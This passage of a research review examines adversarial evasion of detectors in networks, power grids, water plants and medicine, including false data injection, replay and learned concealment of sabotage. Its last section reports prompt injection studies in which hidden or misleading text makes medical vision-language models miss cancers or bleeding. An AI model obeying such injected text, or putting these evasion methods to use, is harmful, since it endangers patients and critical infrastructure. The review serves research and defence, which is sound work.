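These figures understate the effect, because more than half of the malicious records in the second test were unaltered. Alatawi's abstract gives the average success rate of the altered records as 41 per cent, but the results section gives 56 per cent. The detection rates fit the higher figure. Unaltered records made up 53 per cent of the malicious total and altered ones 47 per cent. If the models caught 87 per cent of the former and 44 per cent of the latter, the overall rate would be:

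0.53 × 0.87 + 0.47 × 0.44 ≈ 0.67

With a success rate of 41 per cent, the result would have been about 0.74.

Success depended heavily on the attack method. Three of the most effective methods had median success rates of 82 to 88 per cent across the undefended models: the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction the gradient indicates; projected gradient descent, which takes repeated smaller steps; and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the detector's classification. Others transferred poorly, so testing with only one method could give misleading results.

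Alatawi also compared three defences. Combining the predictions of several ordinary models barely helped, and 52 to 60 per cent of altered records still passed. Adversarial training reduced the average share that passed to 25 per cent. An ensemble of adversarially trained models reduced it to 3 per cent, and only one of the eight attack methods still had any success.

The last result is limited evidence of robustness, because Alatawi trained and tested the ensemble on the same eight methods, with the same substitute network. Another model could correctly identify the method used to alter a record in 97 per cent of cases, so the methods leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned to spot those traces, which would not help against a new method. An attacker could also prepare disguises against a copy of the hardened detector, which the experiment did not allow.

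The experiment also favoured the attacker in two ways. The substitute and the targets learned from the same data, and Alecci and colleagues found that transfer attacks weaken when the data differ. Alatawi also altered the numbers in flow records rather than altering real packets, so some altered records may describe traffic that could not exist.

### Are attacks on network detectors practical?

According to elShehaby and Matrawy, attacks of this kind are impractical. An outsider cannot edit a flow record, because software at the defended site creates it from the packets. To produce a particular record by changing packets, the attacker would need to know which features the detector uses and how it processes them. They agree with Apruzzese and colleagues that an outsider seldom gets feedback, and that an intruder who controlled the detector would have little need to evade it.

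They also argue that an attack can go out of date while the attacker is preparing it. Many organisations retrain their detectors as normal traffic changes, and retraining shifts the boundary between harmless and malicious traffic. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy built three detectors from a public dataset and retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new data. The training data contained no adversarial examples. The attacker had full knowledge of each first-day detector and used that knowledge to attack the retrained versions on the next two days. The table shows the share of malicious records the detectors caught under projected gradient descent.

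| Detector | No attack | Attack on day 1 | Day 2, after retraining | Day 3, after retraining again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine, a simpler model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining weakened the prepared attack, but the standard network still missed about one malicious record in seven on the third day. An attacker who needs only one miss might accept those odds. The test lasted only three days, and the attacker never updated the attack. As elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge, retraining can also make a detector vulnerable to inputs it previously classified correctly.

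*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker never sees the detector's verdicts. The attacker records traffic, makes small random changes and sends it back into the network, while monitoring signs of the detector's workload, such as response time, processor use, memory use and lost packets. Statistical tests then identify abrupt shifts in these signs and the traffic features that best predict them. In the experiment, those features were duration, bytes per second, packets per second and total packets, which the attacker then altered.

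The target was a random forest trained on the same public dataset that elShehaby and Matrawy used. Its accuracy fell from 99.25 to 48 per cent, and the share of attacks it detected fell from 97 to 44 per cent. A separate anomaly detector caught only 16 per cent of the altered traffic.

If these results held on a real network, an attacker could find out which features matter without having inside knowledge or seeing any of the detector's verdicts. But the attacker would still need the workload signals, and an outsider normally cannot see processor and memory use on the detector's machine. Response times reveal little if the detector analyses a copy of the traffic, because the analysis does not delay the original packets. The signals also vary with network load and hardware, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out. The long period of probing also gives defenders more chances to notice the intruder.

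The altered traffic may also have been unrealistic. The published algorithm adds a small amount to each chosen feature separately without making the features consistent with each other, so an altered record may list a packet rate that does not match its duration and packet count.

The rise in false alarms is another problem. The share of alarms that were genuine fell from 97 to 48 per cent. The additional missed attacks alone would have lowered it only to about 94 per cent, so the experiment probably also altered harmless traffic, which an intruder trying to hide would have no reason to do.

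The adaptive attack therefore weakens the objection about access but does not refute it. It also does not address the point about retraining, because Ennaji and colleagues attacked a detector that did not change.

Simple changes made without feedback may be a more realistic threat. In a 2024 experiment that elShehaby and Matrawy describe, an attacker who controlled infected machines padded packets with 1 to 100 random bytes. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector, and the traffic still worked. Retraining would probably make little difference, because the method does not use gradients. However, the effect of padding varied between detectors, and it sometimes made malicious traffic easier to detect. For example, padding ten 500-byte packets to 600 bytes each raises the total from 5,000 to 6,000 bytes. This helps the attacker if the detector associates larger transfers with harmless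 use, but makes detection more likely if it associates them with data theft. Without feedback, the attacker cannot tell which applies.

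## How are detectors in water and power systems evaded?

Attackers evade detectors in water and power systems by sending false sensor readings that are consistent with each other, the physics of the process and earlier readings. A false reading that fails any of these checks can raise an alarm, so the attacker usually has to change several readings together while the plant is running.

### The power grid's residual test

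Grid operators checked for bad readings long before learned detectors existed. A control centre uses meter readings to estimate the state of its grid, mainly the voltages at the junctions, called buses. There are more readings than unknowns, so a faulty meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others.

In a simplified linear model, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* as follows:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

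The matrix *H* describes the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and *e* stands for meter errors. Software finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings *z*. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual readings and those calculated from *x̂*. The test raises an alarm if the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold.

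Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. The best estimate is the average of their readings. The table shows what happens with a threshold of 1 as an attacker changes more of the readings to 13.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No alarm |
| 10, 10, 13 | 11 | −1, −1, 2 | 2.45 | Alarm |
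| 10, 13, 13 | 12 | −2, 1, 1 | 2.45 | Alarm |
| 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Miss |

With two false readings, the test still raises an alarm, but the only correct reading now has the largest residual. Some control software discards the reading with the largest residual and repeats the test. Here, it would discard the correct reading and keep the two false ones, which agree on 13.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the trick in the last row works for any grid that the linear model describes. If the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error the attacker wants to introduce, the estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is the same as the old one:

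(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

If the original readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large the error *c* is, so lowering the threshold does not help. In a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the attacker could usually introduce a chosen error into one part of the state by altering only 10 meters.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has demanding requirements. The attacker has to know *H*, perhaps by breaking into the control centre, and has to alter the right meters. Later research has relaxed some of these conditions. Real grids carry alternating current, which obeys nonlinear equations. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests can fail there too if the false readings are consistent with those equations.

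Attackers can also learn to produce such readings from past measurements, without knowing *H*. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) studies whether these attacks leave statistical traces, such as too little noise. Real meters rarely agree exactly, so three readings of precisely 13 could look suspicious even with a residual of zero.

### What learned detectors add to the residual test

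The residual test checks each set of readings separately, while a learned detector can also compare those readings with earlier hours. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, measured the difference on a simulated 300-bus grid. They used a year of hourly demand data from PJM, a US regional grid operator, and placed sensors at 87 buses. The attacker controlled 10, 30, 60 or 100 per cent of the sensors. The researchers trained ten detectors on examples of normal operation and all eight attacks studied, and set the thresholds to give false alarms in about 5 per cent of normal hours.

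One attack used a neural network to generate complete sets of readings that resembled past ones, without using the current readings. When the attacker controlled every sensor, this attack passed the residual test 95.8 per cent of the time but evaded the learned detectors only 11.7 per cent of the time. The false readings were electrically consistent with one another but did not follow naturally from the readings of the previous hours.

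The researchers' own attack did much better against the learned detectors. It uses past readings from the compromised sensors to estimate how power flows change with voltage, a rough substitute for part of *H*. A neural network then generates changes to the current readings. During training, it is penalized for changes that break the estimated relationships. A second network is trained to distinguish altered readings from real ones, which pushes the first to produce changes that fit the recent history. The attacker needs no model of the grid and makes no queries.

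This attack evaded the learned detectors 84 per cent of the time on average. The best detector overall also checked readings against the equations for alternating current, but the attack still evaded it 74 per cent of the time. The physics checks worked better against cruder attacks. A gradient-based attack evaded one ordinary neural network 90 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent after the researchers added physics checks.

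The false readings left the control centre with a badly wrong estimate of where electricity was being used. Errors at individual buses totalled 22 per cent of demand, or about 4 gigawatts. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the error in total demand averaged only about 30 megawatts, and an operator who watched only the total would have noticed little. Islam and colleagues did not simulate how the grid's controls would respond to these errors.

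A long attack might still raise an alarm. If the detectors had an independent 16 per cent chance of catching it each hour, they would raise at least one alarm during 83 per cent of ten-hour attacks. But they also raised false alarms in about 5.4 per cent of hours without an attack. On the same assumption, 42 per cent of ten-hour periods without an attack would contain an alarm, so an operator could conclude little from a single alarm. These figures are rough because consecutive hours resemble each other.

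### How a water plant's detector reconstructs sensor readings

Water plants rarely have a complete mathematical model like *H*, so their detectors usually learn from recorded data how the readings relate to each other. One kind of detector predicts the next reading, as in the overflow experiment by Zizzo and colleagues. Another kind reproduces the current readings, often using an autoencoder, a neural network trained to copy its input. An autoencoder trained only on normal operation copies normal readings well but unfamiliar combinations badly.

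The detector measures how far the copy differs from the original, which is called the reconstruction error. In the version that Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), this error is the average of the squared differences across all sensors. The alarm threshold is set so that 99.5 per cent of the errors on the training data fall below it. To reduce false alarms, the detector averages the error over several time steps before comparing it with the threshold.

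Suppose that a small plant reports pump speed, flow and pressure, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the threshold is 0.01. The true readings are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. An attacker changes the flow to 0.2 but leaves the pump speed at 0.8. In the training data, flow always rose and fell with pump speed, so the autoencoder might return 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The error is then:

((0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.5)²) / 3 ≈ 0.04

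The alarm sounds, although each reading is normal on its own. If the attacker also changes the pump speed to 0.2, the autoencoder can reproduce the readings closely and the alarm does not sound. The false readings must also change at a believable rate. Any detector that compares consecutive readings would flag a tank that seems to go from a third full to two-thirds full within a second.

Much of the research uses the same few datasets. SWaT comes from a real water-treatment testbed. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, count 449,919 usable records in it, 12.14 per cent of them recorded during attacks. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network used for a competition in 2016 and 2017. It covers tank levels, pressures, flows, pumps and valves, and includes 14 attacks. WADI comes from a real water-distribution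 testbed in Singapore and includes 15 attacks over two days.

### Replay and learned concealment

In the study by Erba, Taormina and colleagues, the attacker sabotages the process and then hides the effects. To do so, the attacker intercepts readings on their way from the plant's controllers to the central computer that supplies the detector. The researchers compared three ways to choose the false readings:

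- **Replay:** The attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back at the same time on a later day.
- **White-box concealment:** The attacker has a copy of the detector, finds the reading with the largest reconstruction error and adjusts it, repeating this until the total error falls below the threshold.
- **Learned concealment:** The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings. During the sabotage, the attacker passes the real readings through it and forwards the output, which looks more like normal operation.

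The table shows the detector's recall (the share of attack records it caught) when the attacker could alter every reading.

| Concealment | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | 0% | 7% |
| White-box | 14% | 7% |
| Learned | 14% | 31% |

Replay was the most effective attack on BATADAL and tied for the most effective on WADI, although it requires no computation and no knowledge of the detector. It works less well for an attacker who controls only some of the readings, because the replayed readings can contradict the live ones. On BATADAL, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 readings generally made the sabotage easier to detect than not concealing it.

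When the attacker could alter only the readings from one controller, replay lowered the detection rate from 60 to 36 per cent on BATADAL, but only from 68 to 64 per cent on WADI. With the same limited control, learned concealment lowered it to 34 per cent on BATADAL and 36 per cent on WADI. White-box concealment cut detection on WADI to 12 per cent by altering just 4 of the 82 readings.

An attacker can train an autoencoder to conceal an attack with little data. On WADI, an attacker who could alter every reading and had recorded 16 hours of normal operation reduced detection to 24 per cent. Once trained, the autoencoder took about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings, far less than the time between readings. It also worked against two detectors with different neural network designs.

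The researchers then tested concealment on the WADI testbed while it was running, manipulating the process five times for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five manipulations without concealment and none with white-box or learned concealment. This is stronger evidence than a test on recorded data because the false readings had to keep up with a real process. However, the sample was small, the attacker could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the alteration instead of breaking into the plant's network.

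### FEVA-ICS: 14 detectors under a query attack

Erba, Taormina and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot send trial inputs to a plant's detector, because a failed trial might raise an alarm. Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, in *FEVA-ICS* (2026), assumed that the attacker can send trial inputs and see whether each one raises an alarm. Their attacker can alter sensor readings but not the on-off states of pumps and valves, and does not know what kind of model the detector uses. They attacked 14 detectors, ten trained on SWaT and four on BATADAL.

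The query attack CorrShift relies on related sensors' tendency to move together. It divides the data into batches of consecutive readings (60 per batch on SWaT) and allows each sensor a change of 1 per cent of its range. It then picks one sensor, shifts it upward, and shifts the others up or down according to whether they normally rise or fall with it. It sends the altered batch to the detector and counts the errors. After repeating this for every sensor the attacker can alter, it keeps the shift that caused the most errors.

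Suppose a tank's level ranges from 0 to 1,000 millimetres, its inflow ranges from 0 to 3 cubic metres an hour, and the two usually rise together. One trial would add 10 millimetres to every level reading in the batch and 0.03 cubic metres an hour to every inflow reading. The curves keep their shape because the shift is constant within the batch. Correlation is only a rough substitute for physics, though. The extra inflow should make the level rise slightly faster, but the altered readings show it rising at the original speed. The shift can also change direction between batches, which creates a small jump.

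The table gives results for all 14 detectors. Accuracy is the share of all records the detector classified correctly, and recall is the share of attack records it flagged.

| Detector | Data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean recall | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | SWaT | 96% | 12% | 85% | 100% |
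| One-class SVM | SWaT | 96% | 12% | 69% | 0% |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 85% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 84% | 50% | 85% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 84% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| Neural network with smoothed input | SWaT | 98% | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Autoencoder | SWaT | 82% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Deep neural network | SWaT | 91% | 1% | 70% | 0% |
| Convolutional neural network | SWaT | 99.7% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
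| Decision tree | BATADAL | 68% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 67% | 26% | 59% | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 78% | 4% | 55% | 37% |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 70% | 0% | 63% | 0% |

CorrShift is designed to turn every correct answer into a wrong one, so the random forest's accuracy was zero, which is worse than guessing. It missed every attack record and raised an alarm on every harmless one. An attacker would usually want only one of these effects.

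The SVM shows why recall can mislead. It caught every attack record under CorrShift, and Ghosh and colleagues count it as one of two detectors that kept some robustness. But its accuracy fell to 12.14 per cent, exactly the share of attack records in SWaT, because it flagged every record and its alarms did not distinguish attacks from normal operation.

The neural network with smoothed input was the only SWaT detector that remained at all useful, but its reported precision implies that it flagged about 37 per cent of harmless records, or about 32,000 false alarms a day at one record per second. The smoothing may have helped because it covers 101 consecutive readings, while CorrShift chooses a new shift every 60 readings, so opposing shifts partly cancel out.

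Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, had mixed results. It did not protect the naive Bayes model. Recall still fell from 85 per cent to zero, and accuracy under attack was lower than without the training. The retrained model scored exactly the same as the original on clean data, so the training may have changed it very little. The decision tree on BATADAL did benefit, catching 37 per cent of attack records under CorrShift instead of none, but even without evasion, nearly nine in ten of its alarms were false.

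### Do these attacks transfer to other plant detectors?

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether altered readings designed for one detector would fool another. CorrShift readings designed for the deep neural network made the random forest misjudge 90 per cent of records. On BATADAL, readings designed for either the decision tree or the nearest-neighbour detector also fooled the other, with error rates of 74 and 96 per cent.

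Attacks did not seem to transfer well between detectors that treat time differently. The SWaT decision tree summarises four consecutive readings at a time, while the convolutional network judges each reading separately. Readings altered to fool the tree caused the network to misjudge only 12.14 per cent of records. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to know how the target detector divides up time, and suggest that defenders could benefit from using detectors with different approaches.

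However, 12.14 per cent is again the share of attack records in SWaT, and a different attack method produced the same figure. The simplest explanation is that the network classified every record as normal. If so, it missed every attack, and the transfer fully succeeded in hiding sabotage.

The successful transfers are also hard to interpret. If the 90 per cent error rate for the random forest covers all SWaT records, false alarms on harmless records could account for most of it. In that case, the forest might have missed anywhere from 20 per cent to all of the attack records.

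### Which attacks could work in a running plant?

Most experiments alter recorded data, which gives the attacker powers that no intruder has. *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Murillo et al., 2024) reviews nine published approaches and identifies three common obstacles.

Some attacks require the attacker to know future sensor readings. For example, if a detector uses the last ten readings to predict the next one, an attacker who wants the prediction to match a suspicious reading at noon has to start altering readings before noon, without knowing exactly what the noon reading will be. A researcher testing the attack on recorded data can look up the noon reading. A later attack by Zizzo and colleagues avoids the need for future readings by assuming that the attacker has an accurate model of how the plant will respond to sabotage. Erba, Murillo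 and colleagues consider such a model hard to obtain.

The attacker could instead wait for the noon reading and then change the earlier ones, but the plant would already have stored those. The attacker would have to alter the plant's database, and the new values would conflict with what the plant had already reported.

Other attacks need data recorded while the plant is under attack to train a substitute detector. An outsider can collect this data only by sabotaging the plant, which would raise the alarm the attacker is trying to avoid.

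Replay has none of these problems, because the attacker needs only recordings of normal operation and a way to resend them. Learned concealment doesn't have them either. White-box concealment can also work in real time if the attacker has obtained the detector.

Concealment attacks carried out in real time can still fail. Erba, Murillo and colleagues emulated the water network used in BATADAL, including realistic traffic between its controllers, and ran 25 concealment attacks on it. The table shows the share of attack records that an autoencoder detector caught in four cases. In a value replay, the attacker replaces the readings in current network packets with old ones. In a packet replay, the attacker resends the entire contents of old packets.

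| Sabotage | No concealment | Value replay | Packet replay | Learned concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain tank 7 by switching off pumps | 86% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Drain tank 7 by falsifying its level | 100% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Make tank 1 overflow | 35% | 47% | 26% | Not tested |
| Make tank 2 overflow | 25% | 32% | 5% | 11% |

For tank 7, the attacker replayed only one of 39 readings, which hid very little. For tanks 1 and 2, replaying several values made detection more likely, as in the earlier experiments on recorded data. Replaying packets for several readings caused software errors that froze some readings at old values. By chance, this fooled the detector better than a correct replay would have. An attacker could not rely on that, and the errors could give network defenders another sign of the attack.

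Learned concealment was also much less effective on tank 7 than on recorded BATADAL data, where it cut detection from 60 to 14 per cent. The incidents and the detector's settings differed, so the emulated network may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

### How much does FEVA-ICS depend on free queries?

CorrShift's near-total success depends heavily on unrestricted queries to the detector. If the attacker can alter 25 of SWaT's 51 readings, choosing one shift takes 25 trials on the same minute of data. A detector in a running plant processes each minute of data only once, so the attacker would have to spread those trials over 25 successive minutes. By then the process would have changed, and many of the trials might have raised alarms. Over the whole dataset, the attack would need about 187,000 trials.

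CorrShift also has to examine all 60 readings in a batch before choosing each shift. A real attacker would have to hold back a minute of data, which operators might notice, or reuse a shift that worked earlier. Ghosh and colleagues did not test either option.

The study that tested CorrShift also tested gradient-based transfer attacks, which use a substitute neural network and give some idea of what happens with less feedback. The random forest still caught between 71 and 79 per cent of attack records under these attacks, compared with none under CorrShift, even when the gradient attacks could make larger changes. The methods differ in other ways too, so feedback from queries may not explain the whole gap.

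An attacker with a private copy of the detector could query it without limit. Buying the same product would not provide a copy, because each plant's detector is trained on that plant's own data. The attacker would have to steal the trained model or record enough data to train a similar one. An attacker with those recordings, however, could use learned concealment instead, which needs no queries and worked in the live WADI test. Blocking queries would therefore stop CorrShift in its published form but leave the detector vulnerable to learned concealment.

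Attackers can also evade a detector without querying it, by changing when data arrives instead of what it contains. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (*Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, 2026) point out that operators increasingly limit and log queries. Their attack targets detectors that summarise industrial network traffic over fixed periods. Suppose a detector counts packets in ten-second windows and an attack sends 20 packets just before a window ends. By slightly delaying half of them, the attacker turns one count of 20 into two counts of 10.

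In tests on two industrial datasets with three kinds of model, this evasion method lowered detection of attacks that send enough packets to spread across windows, but made almost no difference for other attacks. A query attack succeeded more often but needed many queries for each window.

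## Who would evade a medical detector, and how?

The people with the clearest reason to evade a medical detector are those who supply its input and profit from its answer, such as a clinic that photographs a mole and bills an insurer for removing it. Criminals, hostile states and dishonest employees might also want a wrong answer, but they usually have to get into a hospital's network first, and an intruder there often has simpler ways to do harm. Motives and points of access differ between three kinds of detector.

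| Detector | Who could gain from a wrong answer | Where they could reach the data |
|---|---|---|
| Models that read scans, photographs or vital signs | Clinics that earn money per procedure, insurers that want fewer procedures, sponsors of drug trials, blackmailers, anyone who wants to harm a patient | At the camera or sensor, on a disc from an outside clinic, on the hospital's network, or on the way to an outside AI provider |
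| Models that check insurance claims | Doctors and hospitals that submit claims | In the billing codes and notes, which they write themselves |
| Models that watch hospital networks, devices and access to records | Ransomware gangs, data thieves, staff who look up records without a good reason | On an infected machine, or through an employee's account |

### The argument from billing incentives

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) argued that health care could be one of the first fields in which people use adversarial examples for gain. American insurers process billions of medical claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to check them. Doctors and hospitals want the highest possible payment for each claim, while insurers want to pay as little as they can.

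Many providers already shape their claims to get past these checks. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the patient received, is fraud if done on purpose. Other adjustments are harder to classify. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to list metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to list the diseases that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the revised claim is true, but the change may lead the insurer to approve it.

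Finlayson and colleagues expected these tactics to become more technical as insurers asked for more evidence. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest dermatologist could send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking that photographs matched the patient, the dermatologist could make invisible changes to the genuine photograph. Holding the camera at an angle that leads the classifier to misjudge the mole might also work, and an investigator would struggle to prove fraud. A drug company could have a similar motive if a trial's result depended on a model's reading of scans.

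Some people manipulate models for reasons other than money. A doctor might choose certain phrases so that a risk model approves a painkiller the patient badly needs. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that adversarial examples are surprisingly similar to workarounds that fix mistakes, and that the proposed remedies could do more harm than good.

The argument shows that people have a motive, but not that they have acted on it. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, only cruder practices such as upcoding.

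### Experiments on image classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues had shown earlier, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), that such attacks were technically possible. They built three classifiers modelled on leading published systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

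The researchers tried two kinds of attack. The first used projected gradient descent to change pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. The second added a visible patch with a calculated pattern, and the same patch works on any picture. They ran each as a white-box attack and as a transfer attack, in which the substitute was a separately trained model with the same architecture. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

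| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control. Covering part of the picture with an ordinary image did much less damage, so most of the effect came from the calculated pattern.

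An eye doctor could carry out the patch attack without access to the image file by fixing a patch to the camera lens. Every photograph would contain the patch. But anyone who looked at the photographs would see it, so this attack suits a fully automatic system.

The transfer attacks would probably work less well for an outsider who guessed the wrong architecture for the target. However, developers of medical classifiers often start from one of a few public networks, so an attacker could make a good guess.

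Later attacks on chest X-ray models go beyond small pixel changes. *CoRPA* (2025) describes a black-box method that generates images resembling realistic misdiagnoses. Models that strongly resisted conventional attacks were significantly less robust against this method. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) also argues that conventional tests cover too narrow a threat model, and cites evidence that models remain partly vulnerable after adversarial training.

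### Claims-fraud detectors

A provider who wants to fool a claims model has advantages that most attackers lack. The provider writes the input, so almost any change in feature space can be made in a real claim. Each payment or refusal also reveals something about the model, and a large hospital submits claims every day. The main limits are that the altered claim must still pay well and survive an audit against the patient's records.

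Claims models, like network monitors, are used to detect something rare. According to *ML-Driven Approaches to Combat Medicare Fraud* (2025), less than 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. Suppose that 10,000 of a million claims are fraudulent, and that a detector catches them all but also flags 1 per cent of honest claims. It would then raise 9,900 false alarms, about half of all its alarms. If the insurer raises the threshold for flagging claims to reduce false alarms, more fraudulent claims can escape detection.

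Direct evidence of evasion is weak. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) reports a 99 per cent success rate for an attacker who knows neither the training data nor the model's internals. But the dataset has only 1,000 records, and its most important features include incident severity and the size of a vehicle claim, which suggests the data come from motor insurance. The best detector was right only 82.5 per cent of the time before any attack. The method generates records from random numbers, so its success does not show that a particular false medical claim could pass and still earn money.

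### Tampered CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to add tumours to lung scans and another to remove them. Each network redraws a small cube of the three-dimensional scan to fit the surrounding tissue.

Three radiologists, who did not know about the tampering, then examined 80 scans from a public collection. So did a screening program that had won a major lung cancer competition in 2017. In the table, a reading is an error if it disagrees with the patient's true condition.

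| Scans | Radiologists' errors | Program's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with tumours added | 89 of 90 readings (99%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| 30 with tumours removed | 81 of 90 readings (90%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| 10 genuine scans with cancer | 1 of 30 readings (3%) | 0 of 10 |
| 10 genuine scans without cancer | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |

Mirsky and colleagues also report that the radiologists had a 94 per cent error rate on removed tumours and that the attack fooled the program every time. Neither statement matches these counts, which come from their detailed results.

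The researchers then explained the attack and showed the radiologists 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the scans with added tumours and 87 per cent of those with removed tumours, though this trial included only five of each. A cruder method, which pasted in a tumour from another scan, did not fool the one radiologist who tested it.

A separate test showed that an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, the researchers took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital's image network. The scans crossed the network in readable form. The researchers scanned a medical dummy, so they did not alter any patient's diagnosis. They also did not test the whole attack, from interception to a radiologist's verdict, in one run.

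Model hardening would do little against tumours added to a scan, because the program correctly identified what the altered image showed. A digital signature from the scanner would work better, since any later change to the file would invalidate it. The standard format for medical images already allows signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital image network use them.

People can now also fabricate an entire X-ray. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 images, half of them AI-generated. Only 41 per cent of the radiologists noticed the ChatGPT-generated images when they hadn't been told that the set contained fakes. Once told, they distinguished real from fake with 75 per cent accuracy on average. Four AI models scored between 57 and 85 per cent on the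 same task. A fabricated X-ray could support a false injury claim. An insurer might catch it by comparing it with the patient's earlier scans, because anatomy differs from person to person, but a small change to a genuine scan would pass that check.

### Attacks on medical vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. This exposes it to altered pixels and to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the input that the model may treat as an instruction.

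*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue samples. The attacker can change the image or the accompanying text but cannot see inside the model. An outside clinic or malicious software in a doctor's web browser could make such changes. Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers the models missed rose from 22 to 89 per cent for GPT-4o, from 41 to 92 per cent for Reka Core, from 35 to 70 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and from 17 to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

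Faint or tiny text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the Claude models. The sample was small, and because it contained only cancers, the experiment does not show whether the attack can also cause false alarms. The models also missed many cancers without any attack, even though the researchers had chosen images that looked highly suspicious.

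Surgical video offers evidence on both kinds of error. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) used 100 clips and eight tasks, such as finding polyps or noticing a sponge left in the body. It assumes an attacker who can intercept data between the endoscope (the camera inside the patient) and the model. The table shows accuracy across all tasks.

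| Model | No attack | Misleading text in the prompt | Misleading text at the start of the video | Misleading text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |

In a further test, false text made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that was not there. Qwen's accuracy on clips without bleeding fell from 70 to 3 per cent. Text disguised as information from the equipment was usually less effective, but it still lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80 to 50 per cent. A surgeon watching the same video could see the bleeding, so the danger is greatest where staff rely on the model to notice what they have missed.

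An attack can also work without text in the image. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, changed only the background pixels of 1,000 medical images. They used four public image models as substitutes for the target models and sent no trial inputs to the targets. The changes drew the models' attention from the diseased area towards the background. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack scored 0.79 against InternVL, a general model, and about 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

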